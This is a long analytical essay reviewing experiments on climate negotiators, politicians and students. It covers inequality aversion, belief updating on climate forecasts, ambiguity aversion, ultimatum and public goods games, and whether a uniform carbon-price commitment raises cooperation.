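A player who dislikes having more than others may find it worthwhile to contribute in a public goods game. Suppose each token in the common account returns *a* tokens to every player. A player who keeps a token gains 1 − *a*. If everybody else gives everything, that player also ends up one token ahead of the others, which feels like a loss of β. The player therefore contributes if β is greater than 1 − *a*. With the policy-makers' average β of 0.59, the return must be above 0.41, and with the students' average it must be above 0.645. The return in the Mannheim team experiment was 0.4, so a player with the policy-makers' average β would not have contributed there, because 0.59 is slightly below the required 0.6.

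Minding having less than others works in the opposite direction, because it makes free-riders harder to tolerate. Suppose four players have a β of 0.7 and each token returns 0.6, but one of them never gives anything for some other reason. If one of the three contributors keeps back a token, that player gains 0.4 and gets ahead of the other two contributors. The formula averages the gaps over all three other players, so it subtracts 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47, for being ahead of two of them. But keeping the token also narrows the gap to the free-rider, which adds α/3. The contributor therefore goes on giving only if α is below 0.2. Most policy-makers, with an α of zero, would continue, while somebody with the average α of 0.368 would stop.

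Cooperation survives free-riders more easily in the collective-risk game because players lose so much money if the group fails. In the six-player version with a 90% risk, the other five still keep 16 euros each if they make up for one player who gives nothing. According to the formula, a player whose partners are all willing to pay would refuse only with an α above about 2.5, which is higher than any value on the list. With two free-riders, the other four keep only 10 euros each, and a player with the average β would refuse with an α above about 0.6. Most policy-makers would still pay, but those who strongly dislike having less than others would not, and one refusal is enough to make the group fail.

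These calculations assume that negotiators' choices on a list predict how they would behave in a game, and the evidence from students is mixed. Dannenberg and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann in which the formula predicted how a group of players behaved on average in a public goods game, but not what individuals did. In an earlier experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, students with a higher β cooperated more often, though players had learned about their partner's inequality aversion beforehand.

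### Private fairness and national positions

A negotiator who likes equal shares may still have to present a position that ignores them. Dannenberg and colleagues therefore asked participants to imagine that a group of their country's representatives had to fill in the same lists at a climate conference. The table shows what participants expected, in percent.

| Participants | Same choice as mine | More money for the person choosing | Less money for the person choosing | Don't know |
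|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list, α below average | 64 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| First list, α above average | 29 | 47 | 0 | 24 |
| Second list, β below average | 24 | 40 | 21 | 16 |
| Second list, β above average | 41 | 38 | 5 | 16 |

Few participants expected their delegation to care more about equality than they did themselves. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that the private preferences for equality they measured are an upper limit for those of governments. This seems plausible, but people often think of themselves as fairer than others, and nobody could check whether the participants were right about their delegations.

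On the first list, a delegation that takes "more money" also accepts a small share without complaint. Dannenberg and colleagues call this more selfish, but the delegation would be easier to exploit, not tougher. Bornstein and Yaniv's groups behaved much like this in the ultimatum game.

Three years later, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2010) published a revised version, *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?*, with a different emphasis. In the abstract, they describe the aversion to having less as only "moderate" and do not mention students. In 2007 they had taken the similarity between world regions as support for the idea that inequality aversion is "hard-wired" in humans, but in 2010 they conclude from it that national interests explain regional differences in climate policy better than ideas of fairness do.

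The evidence for that similarity is thin. In the 2007 version, participants from the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had an average α of 0.454, compared with 0.302 for everyone else. Their average β was also higher, at 0.640 compared with 0.556. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 7% or 8% of the time, so they may well be real. The experiment also didn't measure national interests, which are only the explanation that remains if fairness doesn't explain the differences.

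*On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) provides more direct evidence on national interests, from a survey. In 2004 the researchers wrote to about 1,500 people whose addresses they had found in UN documents, and 230 replied. Only those who said they had negotiated at a UN climate conference counted as negotiators. The survey covered four rules for sharing the burden of cutting emissions. One gives every person in the world the same right to emit, and another has every country cut by the same percentage. The other two divide the costs in proportion to emissions (the polluter pays) or national income (ability to pay).

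Lange and colleagues used a model of energy markets to estimate what each rule would cost the main parties in 2020. They then asked respondents how strongly each party supported each rule.

| Party | Cheapest rule for it | Rule it seemed to support most | Respondents who saw high or very high support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Polluter pays | Polluter pays | 78% |
| Russia | Equal percentage cuts | Equal percentage cuts | 54% |
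| United States | Ability to pay | Equal percentage cuts | 61% |
| Group of 77 and China | Equal rights per person | Ability to pay | 66% |

In a statistical analysis of all four rules, respondents tended to see the EU, Russia and the United States as less supportive of rules that would cost them more, but the pattern was not clear for the Group of 77 and China. The American result is less convincing because respondents thought the United States was least likely to support ability to pay, the rule projected to cost it the least. Lange and colleagues point out that this rule would have been much more expensive for the country at the income levels of the time, so respondents may have had those levels in mind.

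Respondents also judged their own side more kindly than the other side did. About 97% of those from the EU thought that material self-interest shaped the position of the Group of 77 and China, compared with 75% of those from that bloc. Similarly, 71% of respondents from the bloc thought self-interest shaped the EU's position, compared with 52% of those from the EU. Negotiators were less likely than other respondents to think that pressure from industry mattered, perhaps because they know more about the process or because they prefer to believe that it doesn't matter.

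The survey measured what people thought of national positions, not the positions themselves. Still, its results cast doubt on whether a negotiator's private inequality aversion predicts much about what their delegation will offer. A negotiator who would give up 100 dollars for an equal split can still argue for the version of fairness that costs their country least.

### Changing one's mind about the climate

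Negotiators also need to agree on how serious the danger is. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people at the Paris climate conference in December 2015, including eight heads of delegation. They describe more than half of the sample as active negotiators, but their table of participants lists 104, or 48%. Respondents could also choose roles such as NGO representative, researcher and journalist, so "policymakers" is a loose label for the whole sample.

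Participants first estimated the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries kept the pledges they had made before the conference. The median estimate for staying below 2°C was 8%, though the conference later adopted a goal of "well below" 2°C. The interviewers then showed participants one possible path for emissions after 2030 and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again.

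Most people moved towards the forecasts, but not far. About 19% adopted them almost exactly, and 18% did not change their answers. In the supplement, Bosetti and colleagues report a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. On average, the first answers were 0.41 away from the forecasts and the second answers were 0.32 away. The second answers were only 0.21 away from the first, so people gave more weight to their earlier beliefs than to the forecasts.

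For any given range of warming, negotiators in Paris were 11 to 13 percentage points less likely than the other participants to move their probability estimate closer to the forecast. The evidence for this gap was weaker when the researchers compared all four probabilities together. MBA students playing delegates in a simulated conference began with similar beliefs to the Paris participants but followed the forecasts more closely, and 25% of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly.

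Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to give answers that differed from their country's position. Policymakers were also more confident in their first answers than students were, though confidence didn't explain how much the negotiators changed theirs. The preprint gives another explanation, which the published article omits. The first question left emissions after 2030 open, but in the second, participants had to assume one particular path. Those who knew the politics well may have found that path unrealistic and answered according to their own expectations. If so, they were answering a different question, and their caution is weak evidence of how they treat climate science.

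The two versions also differ on whether this caution was reasonable. According to the preprint, adopting the forecast was the rational response for anyone who was not a climate scientist and had no private information about the models. According to the published article, people who knew about the controversies around such forecasts could reasonably trust their own views more. The experiment therefore shows that policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than students did, but it does not show that policymakers gave them too little weight.

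The way the forecast was displayed also affected policymakers. One third of participants saw a box that covered 90% of the model predictions, with a line for the average. Another third also saw dots for the models outside the box, and the rest saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw all the dots were about 16 percentage points more likely than those who saw the plain box to move their estimate for a given range of warming closer to the forecast. The display made no difference among the students.

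If the two groups really differ, an experiment with students alone would have missed this treatment effect. But the evidence for a difference is weak. The difference was significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis, and the display had no significant effect on other measures of distance, even among policymakers.

*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* gives two sizes for its student sample, 140 in the main text and 113 in the description of methods. The smaller figure is almost certainly the number analysed, because the joint analysis of both groups has 448 more observations than the analysis of policymakers alone, which is 112 students at four answers each. The journal issued a corrigendum in April 2017, but the article's change history lists only corrections to author names in two references.

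The policymakers and students also differed in more than profession. The policymakers were about 42 years old on average and the students about 25, and the students answered five months later, when the outcome of the Paris conference was known.

If negotiators are slow to accept new evidence, better information about an uncertain target would presumably help them even less than it helped the players in the Australian experiment.

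### Betting on unknown odds

Negotiators often have to decide without knowing the probabilities. In a simple example, you can draw a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You choose a colour and an urn, and you win 50 euros if you draw that colour. If you have no reason to expect more of either colour in the second urn, your chance of winning is one half with both urns, so it should not matter which you pick. Many people nevertheless prefer the urn with the known mixture, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

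In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) offered this choice to 80 people at the Paris conference. They counted as negotiators the 43 who represented their governments at the negotiating table. The other 37 were mostly from NGOs and research. Participants could also say that they did not care which urn they used. One in 50 played for real money. Berger and Bosetti repeated the experiment with 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan, for a prize of 15 euros.

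Of the 80 people in Paris, 57.5% preferred the known mixture and 15% the unknown one. Among the students, 70.4% preferred the known mixture. Most people in both groups were therefore ambiguity averse, but this was more common among the students. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

Berger and Bosetti also compared the known urn with two others. In one, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. In the other, one expert believed all the balls were red and another believed all were black. The table shows how many participants had no preference between the urns.

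| Alternative to the known mixture | Negotiators | Other participants in Paris | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mixture | 30% | 24% | 21% |
| Two experts disagree | 19% | 41% | 31% |
| Coin toss decides the colour | 35% | 70% | 71% |

The coin toss tests whether people dislike unknown odds or just find two-stage problems confusing. The chance of winning is again one half, this time unambiguously. Most students saw this, yet most of those who did were still averse to the unknown mixture, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. Aversion to expert disagreement better predicted aversion to the unknown mixture. Of those who preferred the known urn to the one with two experts, 83% also preferred it to the unknown mixture, both in Paris and in Milan.

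On the coin toss, negotiators differed greatly from the other two groups. But only 37% of them came from the mostly rich countries of the OECD, compared with 73% of the other participants in Paris. Among participants from OECD countries, 74% were indifferent to the coin toss, almost the same as among students, compared with 28% of those from other countries. Berger and Bosetti looked at role and origin separately, so we can't tell whether being a negotiator matters in itself.

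They also found that the more "quantitatively sophisticated" participants in Paris were more like the students. They counted people as more sophisticated if their second answers to the questions about global warming were close to the forecasts. But in 2017, Bosetti and colleagues had allowed that people whose answers were further from the forecasts might be well informed and have good reasons to trust their own views. It is therefore doubtful that negotiators were worse with numbers, even though they more often fell into the "less sophisticated" half.

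Ambiguity aversion could help or harm cooperation, depending on how much the players know. If nobody in the Australian game knew the odds of each possible target and every player prepared for the worst, they would aim for 132 dollars when the target lay between 108 and 132. Each player would then give 22 dollars and keep 18, far more than the 4 left to those who give nothing and miss the target. If the target could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, preparing for the worst would mean giving away all 40, so the players would rather give nothing and accept the loss. Real players are rarely this extreme, and we can't infer from the Paris urn experiment how far negotiators would go in either direction, because participants there could always choose the known mixture.

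## Do diplomats and politicians bargain differently from students?

None of the climate negotiators had to reach a deal with another participant. In other experiments, policy and business leaders insisted on a larger share of the money than students did, politicians made unusually generous offers, and state legislators took less from a common fund. Most cooperation experiments are designed to measure how people react when the rules change, and it is less clear whether these groups differ from students in that respect.

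### Dividing 100 dollars

LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, had 102 American policy and business elites play the ultimatum game. Sixty-seven came from government, including former members of the House of Representatives and former officials of the State Department and the Treasury. Another 27 were senior strategists in companies, and eight worked for think tanks or NGOs. For comparison, 132 students and 1,007 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, played the same game. Participants knew they were playing only with members of their own group.

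Everybody played both roles. As proposers, they offered the other player part of 100 dollars. As responders, they stated the smallest offer they would accept, their demand, without knowing what the proposer had offered. The two had a deal if the offer was at least as high as the demand. (This condition is reversed in the article but correct in the players' instructions.) At the end of the study, the researchers drew one game by lottery and paid only the two people in it.

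| | Elites | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 43 dollars | 39 dollars | 43 dollars |
| Average demand | 31 dollars | 25 dollars | 27 dollars |
| Patient choices, out of 20 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Did not think ahead | 22% | 53% | 52% |
| Thought one step ahead | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Thought two steps ahead | 18% | 7% | 3% |

Elites offered more than students (P = 0.04) and demanded more (P = 0.008). Online workers offered as much as elites, so only the high demands distinguished elites from both other groups.

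These demands are puzzling because the proposer in this game never sees the responder's demand, so a higher demand can't raise the offer and can only prevent a deal. LeVeck and colleagues expected people who think ahead to notice this. They also expected patient people to demand less, because patient people put more value on a prize that comes later, as this one would.

The researchers measured how far people think ahead with six versions of the beauty contest. In the version where the number closest to two thirds of the average wins, people who pick at random choose 50 on average. Somebody who expects this picks 33, and somebody who expects others to pick 33 picks 22. To measure patience, the researchers offered 100 dollars in 30 days or a larger sum in 60 days. The average elite was willing to wait for roughly 2 extra dollars, and the average student for about 7.

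Elites were more patient than students and thought further ahead, and both traits were associated with lower demands. In the combined sample, people who thought one step ahead demanded about 6 dollars less than those who didn't think ahead, and people who thought two steps ahead demanded about 10 dollars less. These traits should have led elites to demand less than students, but elites demanded more. When LeVeck and colleagues controlled for both traits, the gap between the groups grew from about 6 dollars to about 11. They write that the two traits worked the same way within each group. Among elites alone, the associations were in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance.

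### Experience, wealth or the other player

LeVeck and colleagues attribute the high demands to experience, because elites with longer careers demanded and offered more. They cite models in which people learn how to bargain from one another. If proposers don't know what the other side will accept, they offer close to half to be safe. People who insist on a lot then lose few deals and do well, so others copy them. On this view, experienced bargainers have learned to demand a lot because it usually works, and they keep doing it in a game where it doesn't help them.

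The article describes the average of 21 years as experience of international diplomacy or policy strategy, but people reported on the questionnaire how long they had worked in their current field. The researchers recruited members of Congress, their chiefs of staff and legislative directors, leaders of government agencies, and top company managers. Many of them may never have negotiated with a foreign government.

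Experience was also closely correlated with age among the elites, so LeVeck and colleagues used the online workers to separate the two. In their fitted lines, the average demand rises from about 19 dollars at age 30 to about 36 at age 60 among elites, but only from 26 to 29 among online workers. Growing older therefore doesn't seem to raise demands much by itself. Young elites also appear to demand less than the average student, so whatever makes elites demanding is probably absent at the start of their careers.

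Learning may not be the explanation, though. People who accept poor deals may leave politics or business before they reach the top, so those who remain would be tough without having learned to be. People who began their careers in the 1970s may also have always been more demanding. A single round of answers can't distinguish these explanations. LeVeck and colleagues partly acknowledge this by leaving open whether learning or selection is at work. To find out, they would have to test the same people again years later.

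Wealth is another possible explanation. Of the 92 elites who reported their income, 62 earned at least 200,000 dollars a year. Only one game in the whole study was paid, so refusing an offer of 25 dollars cost a participant well under a dollar on average, which matters even less to someone with that income. After allowing for age, LeVeck and colleagues found no significant relation between income and demands in either group. But two thirds of the elites were in the highest income bracket, so there was little variation among them and a relation would have been hard to detect.

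Finally, elites knew they were facing other elites, while students faced students. A former official might expect a fair offer from a peer and refuse anything less, but accept 20 dollars from a student. Some elites would have had to play against students to separate the effect of who was deciding from the effect of whom they faced.

LeVeck and colleagues think their result may help explain why poorer countries have rejected climate agreements they considered unfair, even though almost any agreement would leave them better off. That is a large extrapolation from an experiment in which Americans divided a small prize for themselves. A government that rejects a treaty can hope for a better one next year, but a refusal in the ultimatum game is final. Delegations also decide jointly, and student teams in this game were willing to accept less than individuals were.

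But even a difference of 6 dollars could matter in a collective-risk game. In the six-player version with a 90% risk, if the other five players make up for one free-rider, each of them gains 12 euros on average and the free-rider gains 36. A contributor thus gets a quarter of the combined gain of that player and the free-rider. The average student in LeVeck's experiment would just about have accepted such a split, and the average elite participant would have refused it. Nobody knows whether people apply the same standard in both games, but if they do, experienced negotiators would be harder to extort and more likely to let the group fail.

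### Politicians and their opponents

*How Do Politicians Bargain?* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2023) shows that politicians' bargaining depends a great deal on who is on the other side. About 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States played an ultimatum game about dividing 1,000 euros, dollars or francs. The Americans were mostly local politicians, and most of the others sat in national or regional parliaments. The researchers randomly described the other player as a citizen or a fellow politician, and as a supporter of the participant's own party or an opposing one.

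| Other player | Average offer | Average demand |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, own party | 643 | 171 |
| Citizen, opposing party | 527 | 276 |
| Politician, own party | 505 | 294 |
| Politician, opposing party | 449 | 343 |

Politicians offered 54% of the money on average. In earlier experiments, ordinary people in industrialised countries usually offered 40% to 43%. The politicians demanded roughly 25% to 30%, which was similar to what other people demanded.

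The politicians offered members of their own party about 8.5 percentage points more than opponents and demanded about 7.5 points less from them. The bias appeared in all five countries. It was 10 to 12 points towards citizens, about twice as large as towards fellow politicians. Sheffer and colleagues think this suggests that legislatures teach politicians to work with their opponents. But the evidence that the bias differs between the two groups is fairly weak for offers and weaker for demands. Politicians may also favour citizens of their own party simply because they depend on those citizens' votes.

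Among colleagues, the average offer exceeded the average demand by 211 when both belonged to the same party, but by 106 when they belonged to opposing parties. Deals between opponents are therefore probably more likely to fail. In Germany, politicians who faced an opponent of either kind offered 448 euros on average and demanded 422, which leaves little room for agreement. Countries that negotiate with a rival may have a similar problem, although a party opponent is not the same as a foreign power.

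The money was hypothetical, because paying politicians would have been ethically questionable and in some places possibly illegal. Sheffer and colleagues point to earlier research in which people played ultimatum games much the same way whether the stakes were real or imaginary. Politicians have more reason than most people to look generous, though, and in four of the countries the researchers interviewed them in person. An offer of 643 to a citizen is hard to explain as bargaining, since 500 would almost always be accepted. The size of the bias is more trustworthy than the level of the offers, because a wish to look good would probably affect all four kinds of offer.

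Participation also varied, from between 59% and 85% in the three Belgian parliaments to 10% in the German Bundestag and less than 4% among the American officials invited. Sheffer and colleagues didn't run the game with ordinary citizens, so we can't tell whether politicians are more partisan than the people who elect them.

Their experiment helps explain LeVeck's result. Politicians demanded about 10 percentage points more from colleagues than from citizens, which is larger than the gap of 6 dollars out of 100 between LeVeck's elites and students. Much or even all of that gap could therefore be because the elites were facing other elites.

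### Legislators share a common fund

Butler and Kousser (2015), in *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?*, used a game that, unlike the two-player ultimatum game, has a common fund. They ran it with 37 state legislators at a training academy in Colorado, and later with 31 students at Yale. Players sat at tables of four or five. Each table's fund started with 100 points per player, and each player could take up to 100 points from it. The researchers doubled what was left and divided it equally among the players at the table.

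At a table of five, a player lost 0.6 points for each point they left in the fund, the same as for each token contributed in Mannheim. The academy didn't allow payments to legislators, so all players, including the students, earned money for the scholarship fund of a public university of their choice, at one dollar per hundred points.

| Average points taken | Legislators | Students |
|---|---|---|
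| All versions of the game | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Basic version | 16 | 24 |
| After a four-minute discussion | 12 | 9 |

Legislators took less overall than students, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. They also changed their behaviour less from one version of the game to the next. A few legislators took nearly everything each time, which no student did.

Discussion had a large effect on students but no significant effect on legislators, and the difference between these effects was significant. The student results alone would suggest that a few minutes of talk reduces selfishness by more than half. However, as Butler and Kousser point out, legislators had less room to improve because they took 16 points to begin with. After the discussion, the two groups took similar amounts.

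Another change in the rules affected the legislators more. Butler and Kousser multiplied the fund by either 3 or 1.5, and sometimes told only three of the five players which. When the multiplier was 1.5 and only some players knew, the informed legislators took 39 points more than legislators when everybody knew it was 3. Students in the same position reacted much less. The 39-point difference reflects two changes, since the lower multiplier also made leaving money in the fund less worthwhile. Only a dozen or so legislators can have been in this position. The result still suggests that legislators who look very cooperative may use an advantage when they have one. Telling players that they would stay with the same table for an unknown number of rounds made no significant difference to either group.

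Several features of the experiment may have made the legislators look more cooperative than they are. The academy's programme had announced a session on "Building Trust and Cooperation" in legislatures. The students heard the same introduction about cooperation, but only just before they played. Players also revealed their decisions to the whole table, and some legislators would soon be working together again. Negotiators at a climate conference know one another too, so this last feature makes the game more realistic, but the low amounts may be due to the setting rather than the people.

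Playing for a university also matters, because a player who wanted universities in general to have more money should have left everything in the fund, which the researchers doubled. But in the German climate game, representatives who played for their own constituents gave less than people who played for themselves. Politicians may be more generous when the money goes to a good cause than when it belongs to their voters.

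### Do elites respond differently to the same change?

LeVeck and colleagues think that experience makes elites bargain differently, and that researchers who want to predict what elites will do may need to study elites. Butler and Kousser draw a similar conclusion from their study of legislators. An opposing view is that elites are mostly ordinary people who happen to be older, richer and better educated, and that although their baseline behavior may differ, a change in the rules affects them in much the same way as everyone else.

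The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argues for the second view in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). According to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (2022), he collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment with political elites and with members of the public or students. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the others in 39 of the 162 pairs of treatment effects (24%). Chance alone would produce about eight significant differences in that many comparisons, and 19 (12%) remained after a correction for this.

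Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 elites and 20,479 other Americans in surveys from 1975 to 2018. In 2016 the correlation between the two groups' opinions was 0.38, but once Kertzer adjusted for demographic characteristics, it was at least 0.76 in every survey. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the elites' demographics rather than from what they have learned in office.

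Guntermann and Lenz reproduced the main results but found a serious weakness in the comparison of experiments, because most of the treatments had hardly affected anyone. If neither elites nor the public react to a news story, the two effects will be similar, but we learn nothing about whether the two groups would react alike to a story that mattered to them. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and 12 of these (43%) affected elites differently. Of the 30 that had a significant effect on elites, 19 (63%) affected the public differently.

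These percentages probably exaggerate the differences. Many elite samples are small, so only effects that look large reach significance, and some of those look large by luck. Some of the significant differences from the public are therefore due to chance. Guntermann and Lenz themselves consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions. Kertzer's comparison is good evidence that elites and the public don't usually react in completely different ways, but the 12% figure doesn't show that a strong treatment will work equally well on both.

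The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. LeVeck and colleagues compared levels, such as how much each group demanded, in one game. Kertzer compared treatment effects, mostly from experiments on political decisions and attitudes. Elites could demand 6 dollars more than students and still react to an uncertain target just as students do. Butler and Kousser's discussion result suggests that elites might react differently, but the experiment was small and its legislators had less room to change.

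*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck, Victor and Fowler, 2014) offers some support for each view. The researchers measured patience and thinking ahead among US policy elites and students, and asked them about trade agreements. People with more of either trait were more likely to prefer agreements with many member countries. Adding an enforcement mechanism made people more willing to ratify an agreement, but thinking ahead mattered more than enforcement. If the same traits shape what both groups want, researchers can learn something about elites from students who are unusually patient and think ahead. But elites have more of both traits on average, so results from an ordinary group of students will probably understate how much elites want broad agreements.

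In five later experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found that all three groups were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. Politicians in highly competitive districts were among the most willing, so their circumstances may matter more than holding office.

Elites' beliefs about other people may matter as much as their own preferences. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) found that American foreign policy elites think the public is more isolationist than it is. They used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. In an experiment, elites also underestimated how much the public responds to signals from international organisations. A student who plays alone never has to guess what constituents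 want, and the Korean delegates knew what their constituents had suggested because they had to read the suggestions. A negotiator who wrongly believes that voters oppose an agreement may offer less than those voters would like, even if the negotiator is as generous as any student.

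## How can a student result be tested for transfer to real negotiations?

Researchers can't randomly assign governments to two ways of negotiating a treaty, but they can repeat a student experiment under conditions closer to a real negotiation and see how much of the effect remains. They have done this for the proposal that countries negotiate a single commitment that applies to all of them, such as a uniform carbon price. Negotiating a common commitment raised cooperation among students in a Munich laboratory, and it seems to have done so again when students represented countries at simulated UN conferences. The second result is less certain than the first, and neither experiment involved professional negotiators.

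### How a result can fail to carry over

Two groups can cooperate at different levels while a rule has the same effect on both. Suppose students give 8 euros on average under one rule and 12 under another, and diplomats give 13 and 17. A researcher who used the student averages to predict how much diplomats give would be 5 euros too low under each rule, but would correctly predict that diplomats give 4 euros more under the second rule.

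Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, describes an experiment in which Huck and Müller gave people choices between lotteries and counted those whose choices were inconsistent with the standard theory of rational choice. When the imaginary prizes rose from at most 25 euros to millions, the share of people who chose inconsistently rose by 31 percentage points among students and by 28 points in a representative sample of the population. That share was about 15 points higher in the representative sample than among the students in every version of the experiment.

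The effect of a rule can change too, for instance because the people differ. A discussion might persuade half of those who would otherwise give nothing to give 20 euros. If 60% of students would give nothing without the discussion and the rest would give 20 euros, the discussion raises their average contribution from 8 euros to 14. If only 20% of diplomats would give nothing, their average rises from 16 euros to 18. The discussion persuades the same share of non-givers in both groups, but it raises the diplomats' average less because fewer of them would otherwise give nothing.

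The task may also differ, for example in group size. If the experimenter doubles the common account and splits it equally, contributing one euro costs the giver 67 cents in a group of six and 98 cents in a group of 100. The group as a whole gains one euro in both cases, so someone willing to pay up to 80 cents for that gain contributes only in the small group.

People who keep promises in the laboratory may break them when the stakes are higher. For example, a player who would give up at most 30 euros to avoid the guilt of cheating will keep a promise that costs 10 euros but break one that costs 1,000.

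A person's role also changes what they gain from cooperating. In the six-player climate game with a 90% risk, five players who make up a free-rider's share keep 16 euros each, compared with an average of 4 if the group fails. A student therefore gains by paying. But if giving in to a rival would harm a minister's career by the equivalent of 15 euros, the minister would be left with only 1 euro and would do better to refuse, even though the country would lose money.

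Institutions outside the negotiating room can also affect whether a student result transfers. In some experiments an agreement binds the players as soon as they accept it, but many treaties need the approval of national parliaments. If each of four parliaments has an 80% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, all four will ratify only 41% of the time. So a rule that requires every country's consent could do worse than one that lets each country act alone, even if it did better among students.

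### One commitment for all

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries share a goal for limiting global warming, but each decides its own contribution. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed negotiating a uniform carbon price instead. A country that raises its own contribution pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, whereas if it negotiates a higher uniform price, the others have to pay more too.

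Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this idea with 500 people in Munich, most of them in their twenties. Groups of four played a public goods game that had no target, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main version, players had between 80 and 200 points each. Each point invested returned 0.4 points to each of two players, 0.6 to the third and 0.8 to the fourth, until total investment reached 300, the best amount for the group.

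Before investing, players chose whether to join a three-minute negotiation by computer. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three forms. With individual commitments, each participant chose their own investment. With a uniform commitment, the lowest proposal became the minimum for every participant. With a complex commitment, participants had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each participant, much as countries tried to do for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

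A player with a return of 0.4 loses 0.6 points by investing one more point alone. Under the uniform rule, if all four take part and this player has made the lowest proposal, raising it by one point makes everyone invest one more. The player then gets back 1.6 points, for a net gain of 0.6. If somebody else has made the lowest proposal, raising one's own changes nothing. Players therefore have no reason to propose less than they would like everybody to invest. The elected allocators in Pittsburgh had a similar advantage, because their decisions also moved several people's money at once.

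The table shows how much players invested, as a percentage of the best total for the group.

| Type of commitment | Unequal players, enforced | Unequal players, not enforced | Equal players, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Complex | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| Uniform | 83% | 52% | 57% |

When the players were unequal and agreements were enforceable, the uniform commitment nearly doubled investment. Participation was about the same under uniform commitments (82%) as under individual ones (83%). The complex commitment did badly mainly because only 43% of its negotiations ended in agreement. Without enforcement, many people kept to their agreements, although purely self-interested players would have invested nothing under any rule. Players with an unenforced uniform commitment even invested more than those with enforced individual commitments.

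The uniform commitment beat individual commitments in all three columns, by between 16 and 38 points. Its lead over the complex commitment disappeared when the players were equal. Schmidt and Ockenfels attribute this to equal players having an obvious way to share the burden, which makes a complex agreement easier to reach. That fits the 10-point rise in investment under the complex rule, but it does not explain the 26-point fall under the uniform rule, which did more to close the gap.

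Even the largest lead for uniform commitments might disappear if countries have to ratify them. Suppose each of four countries independently has an 80% chance of ratifying and otherwise does nothing. Individual commitments that would deliver 45% of the best total if ratified then deliver 36% on average. A uniform commitment that would deliver 83%, but lapses unless all four countries ratify, has a 41% chance of taking effect and delivers 34% on average.

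### Students at a climate conference

*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) compared individual and uniform commitments in a setting closer to diplomacy. Model United Nations is a student activity in which people represent countries at simulated UN conferences. The researchers worked with student associations to hold six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019, with 120 delegates and 24 chairs. Each conference had two committees of ten delegates, and both committees represented the same ten parties, including the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the European Union. The researchers randomly assigned people to committees and countries.

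The delegates were more practised than ordinary laboratory subjects. On average they had attended three such conferences and spent almost eight hours preparing for this one. They wrote a paper on their country's position and then negotiated face to face at a conference that lasted about seven hours. Each received 20 euros or francs whatever the outcome, and the best position paper won a cinema voucher.

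One committee agreed on a non-binding goal for world emissions in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each country that supported the resolution then set its own binding targets. The other negotiated a carbon price for each of those years, and the prices were binding on every country that supported them. A resolution needed five of the ten votes to pass. To make the outcomes comparable, the researchers told delegates that a price of 60 dollars would keep emissions at their 2010 level and that 120 dollars would cut them by 40%. They assumed that countries voting against a resolution would let their emissions grow by 40%.

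| | Individual commitments | Uniform carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut in emissions, 2030 to 2050 | about 5% | about 20% |
| Cut in 2050, from the fitted trend | 18% | 50% |
| Countries that voted in favour | 80% | 93% |
| Average change by country | from a cut of almost 55% to a rise of 33% | cuts of 12% to 22% |

The laboratory ranking held, but with only six pairs of committees, chance alone could easily produce the difference in average cuts (P = 0.16). Emissions rose by about 8% in 2030 under both formats, and the uniform price was clearly ahead only in 2050 (one-sided P = 0.019). The published abstract therefore concludes only that a uniform price "may yield" larger cuts in the long run. In the working paper, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2021) had stated without qualification that it yields them.

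Hofmann and colleagues had expected fewer countries to support the uniform price than individual commitments, because a country can avoid the uniform price only by staying out. Instead, the uniform price won 56 of 60 votes, and individual commitments won 48 of 60. They report the difference as significant (P = 0.029), but they used a one-sided test in the direction opposite to their prediction. A two-sided test gives P = 0.058, and even that assumes the delegates' votes were independent, although they had spent all day persuading one another.

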